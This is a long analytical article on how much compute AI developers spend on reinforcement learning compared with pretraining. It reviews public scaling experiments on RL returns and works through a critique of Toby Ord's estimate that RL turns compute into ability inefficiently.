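In June 2025, Patel and AJ wrote that AI labs were generally using little compute for RL compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart whose bars for RL and pretraining compute were about equal. Both accounts could be right if xAI was an exception.

Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, but did not split the total between pretraining and RL. If the equal bars represent equal spending, RL cost about $250 million. At the price Josh You used, about $6 million for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that would buy roughly 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about half as much if RL used the chips half as efficiently. RL would then have reached his threshold, or come close to it, two months after he published his forecast. But this calculation assumes that an unnumbered bar chart is drawn to scale, and xAI has not published a figure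 to check it against.

Cursor made a more definite claim in February 2026, saying that Composer 1.5's post-training had used more compute than its base model's pretraining. To get there, Cursor increased RL 20-fold over a few months, about the rate the forecast assumed. But the claim covers all post-training, not just RL, and Cursor did not say whether it measured compute in GPU-hours or FLOP.

The claim for Composer 2.5 is larger. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the model's compute went into "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5. If the other 15% is what Moonshot spent on Kimi K2.5, Cursor's own training used 5.7 times as much compute. But Cursor has said that its training of Composer 2, which uses the same base, began with continued pretraining on more text. The "additional training" for Composer 2.5 presumably includes a similar stage.

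To exceed Moonshot's 15% of the compute, RL needs to make up only 18% of the 85% that Cursor added, which seems very likely. To exceed all the pretraining, including Cursor's, it needs to make up at least 59% of what Cursor added. That may well be true, since Cursor emphasises RL in everything it publishes about the model, but the 85% figure alone doesn't establish it.

Cursor was also unusual in starting with another company's finished model and spending nearly all its own budget improving it for programming. A developer that pretrains its own large model has to split its budget between pretraining and RL. An RL run could use more compute than Kimi K2.5's pretraining and still use far less than the largest pretraining runs elsewhere.

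Growth in RL compute now has to slow. Cursor's next model will use ten times as much total compute as Composer 2.5. If the 85% for Composer 2.5 were all RL, and the new model used no pretraining, RL compute could grow by a factor of only 11.8. The increase will be smaller because a model trained from scratch needs a lot of pretraining. Cursor can no longer repeat the 20-fold jump by giving RL a larger share of the compute.

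### What GPT-5's smaller training run implies

The best evidence for OpenAI is an outside estimate. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) argued that GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, though the exact amounts were uncertain. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

Until reasoning models appeared, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimated that the new RL methods let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training using the new methods performs as well as an older one with $200 million and $2 million. These figures are illustrative, and a note in the article suggests that GPT-4.5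 actually cost closer to $500 million.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it didn't because that would have needed more time, experiments and training problems than it had. OpenAI was also under competitive pressure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You as saying that OpenAI considered it "a big disaster" that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

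None of this establishes the ratio of RL to pretraining compute in GPT-5. In the example above, raising post-training to $20 million would match pretraining, yet the $40 million total would still be about a fifth of the original model's $202 million. A small total is as consistent with RL at 10% of pretraining as with RL at 100%. But a smaller pretraining run does make it easier for RL to catch up.

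According to Epoch AI, o3 was among the leading models that used less than three times GPT-4's training compute in total. In a model trained with that much compute, RL compute could exceed pretraining compute and still be far below the compute used in the largest training runs.

Epoch AI repeated the warning that RL growth would have to slow because of its effect on the total training budget. Tripling RL compute adds 2% to the total when RL is a hundredth of pretraining, but doubles the total when the two are equal. Epoch expected the current growth rate to last not much more than another year, which would put the slowdown around the autumn of 2026. It also expected "GPT-6" to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of data or RL environments proved harder to overcome than it thought.

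OpenAI has said little since then that would help answer this question. On 18 August 2026, after a security incident involving its agents, it announced that its largest planned frontier RL run was on hold. It later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it restarted the run on 28 August. "Largest planned" ranks the run among OpenAI's own projects but gives no amount of compute. There is no known outside estimate of RL compute for any closed 2026 model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI.

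### RL outside the final run

These comparisons all concern the training of particular models. Companies also use RL in experiments and in models they never release, and they can spend more on this than on the final run. Denain and Wu used the IPO filings of MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on R&D compute, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
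|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The last column's figures for the Chinese companies come from estimating the compute behind each model released within roughly the same period, allowing a three-month delay, and converting it to dollars. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, although its R&D total still includes the experiments behind them.

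The study does not separate RL from pretraining, in either final runs or other compute. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion of its 2024 R&D compute budget outside final runs. If 11% of that went to RL experiments and unreleased RL models, OpenAI spent as much on them as on all its final runs combined. The $4.5 billion also includes pretraining experiments, so a full count could substantially raise or lower the ratio of RL to pretraining compute.

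A company whose final model used little RL may still have spent heavily on finding out which RL methods work, so its claims about that one model are limited evidence of its priorities.

### The outcome for each developer

| Developer | Latest evidence | Has RL caught up with the model's own pretraining? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 10% of pretraining cost for V3.2; no share in V4's introduction | Probably not for V3.2; unclear for V4, where the answer depends on counting the specialists |
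| Cursor | 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into additional training and RL | Very likely for Kimi K2.5's pretraining; less certain if Cursor's continued pretraining counts too |
| xAI | Roughly equal bars for Grok 4, without units | Possibly, on the company's word |
| OpenAI | Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less total compute than GPT-4.5 | Unknown |
| Anthropic and Google | No published ratio known | Unknown |

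Cursor's result matches the forecast's timing but doesn't meet its threshold, because a programming model built on an open base is not among the largest training runs. Grok 4 might have met the threshold early. The forecast was mainly about companies like OpenAI, whose last published ratio for RL compute is the tenfold increase from o1 to o3. Without a more recent ratio, outsiders can't tell whether the growth of OpenAI's RL compute has slowed.

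## What have open experiments found about returns to RL compute?

Some researchers have published the compute, settings and fitted formulas behind their RL experiments, so readers can check the kinds of claims they have to take on trust from OpenAI or xAI. The largest such study is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by researchers at Meta and five other institutions. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, 100,000 of them on a single run. After comparing many training techniques, they combined the best existing ones into a recipe they call ScaleRL.

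### The S-shaped curve

The team trained two models, one with 8 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token. The RL problems came from Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team kept 1,000 of them out of training, and every 100 steps the model attempted each of these 16 times. The average pass rate is the score R in the team's formula:

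R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

The symbols mean the following:

- C is RL compute, here in GPU-hours.
- R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the asymptote, so A − R₀ is the most that RL can add.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises. At ten times C_mid, the model has made 91% of its gain if B is 1 and 98% if B is 1.7.

Plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, the formula gives an S-shaped curve. The score rises slowly at first, quickly around C_mid, and slowly again as it nears A. For the 100,000-hour run on the 8B model, the team fitted A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. The table shows what these values imply. Its last column assumes for illustration that RL can add 40 percentage points in total.

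| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain | Slope per decade, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 26 |
| 10,909 | 50% | 39 |
| 25,000 | 80% | 25 |
| 50,000 | 93% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 3.5 |

The slope falls more than tenfold between C_mid and the end of the run. The log-linear formula used earlier, score = a + b × log₁₀(C), approximates such a curve well only in the middle. Extending the slope measured there would badly overestimate the later gains.

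The curve is also much steeper than the one OpenAI showed. The ScaleRL run goes from 10% to 90% of its gain with only a 13-fold increase in compute, while the o3 launch chart climbs from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. An S-shaped curve from 0% to 100% would need a B of about 0.33 to rise that slowly. OpenAI plotted scores on a different test, AIME, but the training setup may matter more. ScaleRL's formula describes one model trained on one fixed set of problems, while OpenAI's chart covers at least two models. The company could have added harder problems or allowed longer rollouts between them, which would keep the line rising after a fixed recipe had levelled off.

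### Predictions checked on longer runs

To test the formula, the team fitted it to the first part of a run, extended the curve and then continued training. They fitted the 8B model's curve on data up to 50,000 GPU-hours and checked it at 100,000, and fitted Scout's on data up to 16,000 GPU-hours and checked it at 45,000. Both runs closely followed the predicted curves. The team repeated this check on many smaller runs, fitting to 8,000 GPU-hours and continuing to 16,000.

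These tests are less demanding than the large numbers make them look. According to the team's fit, the 8B model had made 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and the next 50,000 would add only another 5% of it. Since R₀ can't be below zero, that is at most 3 percentage points of score. A guess that the score would stop rising would have been nearly right. Scout's test was somewhat harder, because the curve predicted a rise from 90% to 98% of the gain, or up to 6 points.

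The tests are evidence against a log-linear trend. On the fitted curve, doubling compute from 25,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours added 13% of the total gain. A log-linear trend would have added another 13% with the next doubling, but the run gained less.

The team also tried a power law, R = A − D / C^B, the usual form for pretraining. Fitted to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave an asymptote of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the asymptote to 0.74. The S-shaped formula gave 0.645 in both cases, close to where the run levelled off. The two formulas become the same when C is much larger than C_mid, so the power law gave the right answer when the team fitted it only to late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours, but a prediction is less useful by then.

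To estimate the error on A, the researchers repeated the ScaleRL recipe in three independent runs. The fitted values differed by at most 0.015 in either direction, and they adopted a margin of 0.02. This margin covers chance differences between runs that had almost levelled off, but not the error from fitting a curve too early or choosing the wrong formula. They also searched only values of A between 0.45 and 0.80, so the fit could never have returned the 1.0 that discredited the power law. That limit probably made no difference for the large run, whose 0.645 is well inside the range, but it would hide the same problem in a run with less informative data.

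Even the margin of 0.02 may be slightly small. The team varied the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 while keeping the total fixed, and judged the curves essentially unchanged. But the fitted asymptotes ranged from 0.585 to 0.610, a spread of 0.025.

### Recipes that lead early and finish lower

The asymptote depends on how developers run RL, even on the numerical precision they use. ScaleRL's setup uses one group of chips to generate rollouts and another to update the model. The two groups run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio between these probabilities, which small rounding errors can distort. When the team computed the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers on both groups, the fitted asymptote of their baseline recipe rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

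The nine-point gain from more precise arithmetic is large, but it partly reflects a fragile baseline. The baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so its ceiling of 0.52 comes from a curve fitted to a short run, and the model might never have reached it. When the team removed the 32-bit fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe, the 8B model did about as well, but Scout did worse. Other parts of the recipe evidently protect the smaller model from the errors that the fix addresses.

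Some choices make a recipe look worse at first but better later. The table lists fitted values for several ScaleRL runs, all on the 8B model except Scout. The standard run used batches of 768 rollouts and limited each rollout to about 14,000 tokens.

| Run | C_mid, GPU-hours | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Batches of 512 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| Batches of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
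| Rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

At 10,000 GPU-hours, the standard run had made 93% of its total gain, while the run with longer rollouts had made only 44%. A developer who compared the two at that point would have chosen the shorter rollout limit, although its ceiling is 3.5 points lower. Small batches also look better early but have a lower ceiling. With small batches, progress on outside benchmarks stalled even as scores on the 1,000 held-out problems kept improving.

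The team compared ScaleRL with recipes based on those of DeepSeek, Mistral and MiniMax, and on DAPO, a published RL method. ScaleRL reached the highest asymptote. The other recipes were reconstructions on the team's own systems, sometimes with changes, so they don't show how well the original developers' training worked. The team's version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours because too many rollouts ran into the length limit. The formula describes recipes that keep working, so it can't predict such a collapse.

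### Why early data may not fix the ceiling

Suppose two recipes both start from a score of zero and have B = 1. The first has A = 0.6 and C_mid = 1, and the second has A = 0.9 and C_mid = 1.5, with compute in any unit. The formula gives these scores:

| Compute | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.89 |

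The early scores agree because, when C is much smaller than C_mid, the formula reduces to R ≈ A × C / C_mid, and A / C_mid is 0.6 for both recipes. Early data can establish that ratio but not A and C_mid separately, so it can't distinguish a low ceiling that the model approaches quickly from a high one that it approaches slowly.

A better test would not help much at a compute of 0.1, where the scores differ by 0.17 percentage points. With 1,000 problems and 16 attempts at each, as in the ScaleRL study, chance alone produces a standard error of up to about 0.18 points. At a compute of 1, the gap is 6 points and easy to see. This example fixes B and R₀ in advance, but a researcher with real data also has to estimate B, so more curves fit.

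The ScaleRL predictions worked because the team fitted them to runs well past C_mid. The data covered 50,000 hours for the 8B model, nearly five times its C_mid, and 16,000 hours for Scout, nearly four times its C_mid. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) concluded that nobody can reliably identify the ceiling without runs long enough to level off. Most of their runs stopped before levelling off, so they fitted a straight line and reported only the gain for each tenfold increase in RL compute.

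### A power law across model sizes

The ScaleRL study used only two models, so it can't show how returns change with model size. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied that question using Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba that share one design. They trained models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others from the same collection.

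They measured the share of test problems that the model got wrong and called it the test loss, L. They describe its relation to compute as log-linear, but the phrase means something different here. The log-linear formula above relates the score itself to the logarithm of compute. Tan and colleagues took the logarithm of both quantities:

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

N is the number of parameters, k(N) is the model's learning efficiency, and E(N) sets the height of the line. This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by the same factor, 10^(−k). A model that gets 40% of problems wrong therefore gains twice as many percentage points from the next tenfold increase as a model with the same k that gets 20% wrong.

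Larger models learned more efficiently, but with diminishing improvement:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

For the models with only pretraining, one fit gives K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13 billion parameters. The table shows what these values mean in practice.

| Model size | k | Error rate after ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 90% of what it was | 2.5 million times |
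| 32 billion | 0.096 | 80% | 1,400 times |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 77% | 440 times |
| No limit on size | 0.135 | 73% | 170 times |

Efficiency doubles between 7 and 32 billion parameters but rises by only about a fifth between 32 and 72 billion. At equal compute, the 32-billion model was at first ahead of the 72-billion one because each step uses less compute in a smaller model, so it could take more steps.

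Tan and colleagues predicted the efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model from the smaller models and found close agreement. Their published constants give a prediction of about 0.122, compared with 0.114 from the larger model's own training. But they have a formula only for k, not for E, so the test covers how quickly the larger model improves but not its starting score.

The runs were short, about 100 steps of 512 problems each, and the researchers ordered the problems from easy to hard. A model halfway through training had therefore seen only the easier half, so its later progress reflects harder problems as well as more compute. The researchers also left rollout generation out of their compute figures, though this should barely affect the slopes.

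The power law has no ceiling below a perfect score. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped formula with a ceiling to the same experiments. When fitted to only the first 30% of the steps, it also predicted the rest of each curve well. Both formulas can therefore describe these runs, even though they predict different results with unlimited compute.

### Mathematics, coding and planning

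Companies usually chart scores on public benchmarks, whereas the fits above use problems from the same collection as the training set. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested predictions on public benchmarks. They trained Qwen3-14B, another of Alibaba's open models, in two runs. The first used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the second added 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both the S-shaped and the log-linear formula to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350. Rollouts grew longer, so 1.75 times as many steps took nearly twice the compute.

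On mathematics benchmarks, the scores after step 200 consistently followed the predictions. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and ACPBench, a planning test, deviated more from the predictions. Averages over five benchmarks were smoother than the individual results, so a chart of an average can make training look more predictable than it is on any one task.

Neither formula fit better in both runs. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with programming problems levelled off and followed the S. Changing about a tenth of the training problems was enough to reverse the result. Cheng and colleagues also derived both formulas from a simplified mathematical model in which RL makes a language model choose some reasoning strategies more often than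 others. In that model, each formula is a good approximation over a limited range of compute, so a close fit within such a range is weak evidence for either one.

The early data don't determine the fitted ceilings well, and Cheng and colleagues warn that these values don't establish how well the model could eventually do. Training on mathematics alone raised the LiveCodeBench score from 29.4% to 35.3%, and the S-shaped fit put the ceiling at 100%, the highest value the researchers allowed. For the run that included programming, fits to the same LiveCodeBench scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in steps.

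The fitted slopes are more informative, at least within the range of the data. Converted to decades, they are as follows for AIME 2024:

| Training problems | Points per decade of GPU-hours | Points per decade of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13 | 18 |
| Mathematics and programming | 22 | 31 |

Ord read a slope of 16.5 from OpenAI's o1 chart, which lies between the two GPU-hour slopes of 13 and 22. This doesn't show that OpenAI's training was similar, because the same base model produced both slopes with a modest change in the training problems. In these experiments, measuring compute in steps instead of GPU-hours raises the slope by about 40%.

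### The base model and the number of attempts

The slope also depends on pretraining. Shen and colleagues studied this with chess, where they could control everything the model had seen. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

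Models with more pretraining started higher and also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. This slope grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. If a chart doesn't identify the base model, its slope therefore can't be attributed to RL alone. A company's next RL run may improve faster because it starts from a better pretrained model, even if the RL method hasn't changed.

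Shen and colleagues also asked how much of a fixed compute budget should go to RL. For their 20-million-parameter model, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With a small budget, extra RL could not make up for a weak starting model. These are tiny models playing chess, so the percentages don't indicate what share of compute a large developer should use for RL.

All these returns are for a single attempt at each problem. When Shen and colleagues allowed 16 attempts, the share of puzzles solved at least once (pass@16) barely changed during RL, and sometimes fell, for the three largest of the four models in this comparison. Meta, by contrast, claimed that Muse Spark's pass@16 grew log-linearly, though only on its training problems.

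Cheng and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts at each problem and found both gains and losses after RL in the share of problems solved at least once. Training on mathematics raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt score on AIME 2024 from 15.7% to 33.5%, but the share it solved at least once fell from 90% to 83%. That is a difference of two problems out of 30, and it could easily be chance, because the original model had solved one of them only three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model almost always failed, the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%.

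### Which models, problems and amounts of compute the tests cover

The table lists the studies that checked a prediction against later or larger runs. It includes one study of game-playing programs because its tests reached much further than those on language models.

| Study | Models | Training problems | Test problems | Furthest prediction checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* | 8B model; Llama 4 Scout | Mathematics, with code in one run | 1,000 from the training collection | 2 times the fitted compute for the 8B model, 2.8 times for Scout |
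| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 72B | Mathematics | 500 from the training collection | About 3.4 times the fitted data; efficiency of a model 2.25 times as large |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Mathematics, with code in one run | Public benchmarks in mathematics, coding and planning | Nearly 2 times the fitted compute |
| Zheng and colleagues | Small game-playing networks | Two video games | New levels of the same games | 10 times the fitted compute for each formula, 100 times for a final run |

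For language models, the longest tested extrapolation along a training run covers about a threefold increase in compute. The o3 launch chart spans a factor of 10,000, including a tenfold increase in the final step from o1 to o3. None of these tests shows that a curve fitted to a model like o1 could predict the performance of a model like o3.

The problems are also narrow, and most are mathematical. Tan and colleagues found almost no benefit outside mathematics, and some of their larger models got worse at logic puzzles. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training on mathematics improved programming scores but lowered the score on a test of tool use from 30.9% to 22.7%. These studies provide little evidence about returns for agents that work on a task for hours, which companies such as Cursor now use much of their RL to train.

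ScaleRL's ceiling may also reflect a shortage of problems. The team scaled compute by training repeatedly on the same 52,000 problems. If the largest run used batches of 2,048 rollouts, with 16 per problem, its 7,400 steps equal about 18 passes through the set. Tan and colleagues found that they could train a 7-billion-parameter model on each problem up to 25 times with no clear drop in performance compared with training once on more problems. Their runs were much shorter, though. A company with a steady supply of new, harder problems might reach a higher ceiling than 0.645.

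The largest open run, ScaleRL's, took about 100,000 GPU-hours, close to the figure for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, although ScaleRL's chips were newer and faster. With the same batch size and rollouts of at most 14,000 tokens, the 8B model generated no more than about 210 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, the run used at most roughly 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. The rough estimates for o3 range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

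In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test. They trained networks to play Starpilot and Craftax, two games that generate new levels automatically. They trained separate networks for each compute budget, with 10 repeats of each set-up, so every point on their charts is a finished run. The language-model studies mostly measured a single run repeatedly. Measuring partway through a run matters less for ScaleRL than it did for Kaplan and colleagues, because the ScaleRL team kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up.

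The choice of score made a large difference to how well results extrapolated. Average points per game extrapolated poorly, because a network can learn a lot before it earns the next reward. Zheng and colleagues instead had every network play the same levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and turned the wins into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. These ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the trend continued at much larger budgets. In Craftax, the gain was about 224 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

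Even in this controlled setting, the best network size in Craftax did not always grow with the budget. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should not expect every RL task to have a scaling law.

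## Does RL training bring poor returns, as Toby Ord argues?

Open experiments use far less compute than the largest companies' runs, so anyone forecasting what more RL will achieve has to rely on the companies' own charts. In October 2025 Ord used them to argue that RL turns compute into ability very inefficiently. He estimated that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much RL compute as companies were already using. The charts do suggest that extra RL compute raised o1's AIME score less than extra test-time compute did. The figure of a million is much less certain, because other reasonable inputs to the estimate give between 1,000 and 250,000.

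The argument has five steps:

1. On the o1 charts, the line for RL compute is about half as steep as the line for test-time compute. The same gain in score therefore takes twice as many decades of RL compute. To match 100 times the test-time compute, a company needs 10,000 times the RL compute.
2. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Two earlier studies suggest that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the test-time compute.
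3. By the first step, 1,000 times the test-time compute is worth 1,000,000 times the RL compute. That is the price of one GPT generation's improvement through RL.
4. RL has been a good deal so far only because it started as a tiny part of the cost of training. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5.
5. Cheap gains from RL are therefore nearly over, and further gains from compute will have to come mostly from longer answers, which cost money every time someone uses the model.

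The first three steps reduce to a short formula. Suppose a decade of pretraining compute is worth p decades of test-time compute, and a decade of test-time compute is worth r decades of RL compute. One GPT generation is two decades of pretraining, so it takes

2 × p × r decades of RL compute

Ord uses p = 1.5 and r = 2, which gives a factor of a million. Because p and r are in the exponent, small errors in them change the result a lot.

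### Is RL compute worth half as much as test-time compute?

Ord read slopes of 30 points per decade for test-time compute and 16.5 for RL compute from the o1 charts, so r is 1.8 before rounding. With that value, the formula gives 5.4 decades, or about 250,000 times the RL compute. Rounding 1.8 up to 2 made Ord's final figure four times as large.

Ord's evidence for the RL slope comes only from OpenAI's AIME charts, but he has more evidence for the test-time slope. Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, also goes from about 20% to 80% on a version of AIME with 100 times the tokens, and several OpenAI models follow a similar slope on ARC-AGI-1. He adds that some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

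He therefore looks for support in charts that compare models at different numbers of tokens. On one, o3 matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. OpenAI had disclosed that o3 used ten times o1's RL compute, so one decade of RL compute raised scores about as much as half a decade of test-time compute, and r is again 2.

This is useful evidence, although the two models probably differ in other ways. In an analysis of early reasoning models, Epoch AI considers it very possible that o3 started from GPT-4.1, a newer base model than GPT-4o, o1's likely starting point. If so, some of the token savings came from the better base model rather than from RL, and r would be higher than 2.

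The comparison of o3 with GPT-5 is much weaker. GPT-5 also needs about a third of o3's tokens on SWE-bench (software-engineering tasks) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). Ord writes that this would fit a tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much GPT-5 used. If it used three times as much as o3, r would be about 1, and RL would be as good a use of compute as longer answers. If it used 100 times as much, r would be 4. Ord has to assume r = 2 to estimate GPT-5's RL compute, so the comparison can't confirm that value.

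### What is 100 times the pretraining compute worth?

For p, Ord relies on two studies that predate o1. Jones (2021) trained programs to play the board game Hex using the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero, in which a program learns by playing against itself and searches possible continuations before each move. Jones found that ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the test-time compute. At that rate, 100 times the training compute replaces about 225 times the test-time compute, well short of 1,000. This makes p about 1.18, and with r = 2 the required increase in RL falls from a million-fold to about 51,000-fold.

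A bigger problem with using this result is that Jones's programs learned entirely through RL, without pretraining, so his exchange rate is between RL compute and test-time compute. Ord estimated the same rate from the o1 chart, and the two estimates disagree. In Hex, a tenfold increase in RL compute was equivalent to slightly more than a tenfold increase in test-time compute, while for o1 it was equivalent to about a threefold increase. Hex is a poor guide to language models, but that is also a reason not to use it for p.

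The other study, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), estimated that on sequential reasoning tasks, a developer could cut training compute by a factor of about 100 by using 100 to 1,000 times more compute at test time. Ord uses the top of this range. At the bottom, p is 1 and the required increase in RL compute is 10,000 times.

Villalobos and Atkinson also found that the exchange rate between training and test-time compute depends on the task and on how good the model already is. When they repeated Jones's Hex experiments, 10 times the training compute was worth about 40 times the test-time compute for weak players. For strong players, 40 times the training compute was worth only about 13 times the test-time compute. On programming problems where the model could make unlimited attempts, 100 times the training compute was worth 1,000 to 10,000 times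 the test-time compute. At 10,000 times, p is 2 and Ord's million becomes 100 million, so his figure could be too low or too high.

Neither study measured the effect of longer chains of reasoning. Villalobos and Atkinson had too little data to include that method in their calculations, and worked mainly with search, repeated attempts and changes to model size. Ord's calculation therefore takes p from one kind of test-time compute and r from another.

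### Recalculating the million

A commenter on Ord's essay proposed a simpler correction. Ord's figures imply that a given gain takes three times as many orders of magnitude of RL compute as of pretraining compute. The commenter guessed that the true ratio was 1.5 to 2, in which case a gain equal to one GPT generation would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute.

The table compares these possibilities. The third column assumes a model that initially uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining. The last column shows how long the increase would take if total training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the rate that Josh You of Epoch AI gave in 2025.

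| Assumptions | Increase in RL compute | Increase in total training compute | Years at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's figures (p = 1.5, r = 2) | 1,000,000 times | 500,000 times | 9.5 |
| Slope ratio before rounding (p = 1.5, r = 1.8) | 250,000 times | 125,000 times | 8.5 |
| Jones's exchange rate (p = 1.18, r = 2) | 51,000 times | 25,000 times | 7.3 |
| Low end of Villalobos and Atkinson's range (p = 1, r = 2) | 10,000 times | 5,000 times | 6.1 |
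| Commenter's lower guess (p × r = 1.5) | 1,000 times | 500 times | 4.5 |

The estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, but even the lowest, a 500-fold increase, would cost $250 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $500 million for Grok 4 and assuming the price of compute stays the same. Ord's conclusion that RL compute alone won't soon deliver another GPT-sized improvement therefore holds even if his arithmetic is far off, provided that RL methods don't improve. His illustration of the cost would not hold, because it depends on a millionfold increase, which he calculated would mean replacing every GPU in xAI's Colossus with five new data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity.

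Epoch AI's analysis allows a rough independent check. Epoch fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match each reasoning model. Matching o1 on GPQA Diamond would have taken about nine times as much as GPT-4o used. Across three benchmarks and several models, the estimates range from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

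OpenAI's o3 chart covers a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. By Ord's figures, that should be worth about as much as a 20-fold increase in pretraining compute, which is close to Epoch AI's central estimate. By the commenter's lower guess, it should be worth more than a 400-fold increase, which is outside Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI's estimates also include the benefit of longer answers, so RL's own contribution should be smaller than those estimates.

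This mildly favours Ord. Epoch AI calls parts of its own method "quite suspicious" and warns that the method may underestimate the gain because it ignores improvements in pretraining methods between the models used to fit the curve.

### Six decades of extrapolation

All the figures in the table assume that the exchange rates stay constant over a huge range. For language models, open experiments have checked predictions over only about a threefold increase in compute within a training run. The longest test, on video games, covered a hundredfold increase. Even when *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* used trial runs of 3,500 to 8,000 GPU-hours to choose the recipe for a final run of 100,000, the increase was only about 12- to 29-fold.

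OpenAI's o3 chart covers four tenfold increases in compute, but it can't show what another six would bring. At 15.5 points per tenfold increase, six would add 93 points, and o3 already scores 88%. The improvement would have to appear on a series of harder exams, and Ord has to assume that RL and test-time compute keep the same relative value on each one. Ord himself describes the straight lines on the o1 charts as presumably the middle of an S-curve, and the ScaleRL runs flattened within a hundredfold increase in compute. A company that kept the same recipe and problems might therefore do worse than he predicts.

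### When does a tenfold increase stop being cheap?

The cost argument needs much less extrapolation. If RL costs R times as much as pretraining, increasing RL tenfold multiplies the total training cost by (1 + 10R) / (1 + R). The table gives the results, with the pretraining cost set to 1.

| RL cost before the increase | Total cost before | Total cost after | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
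| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

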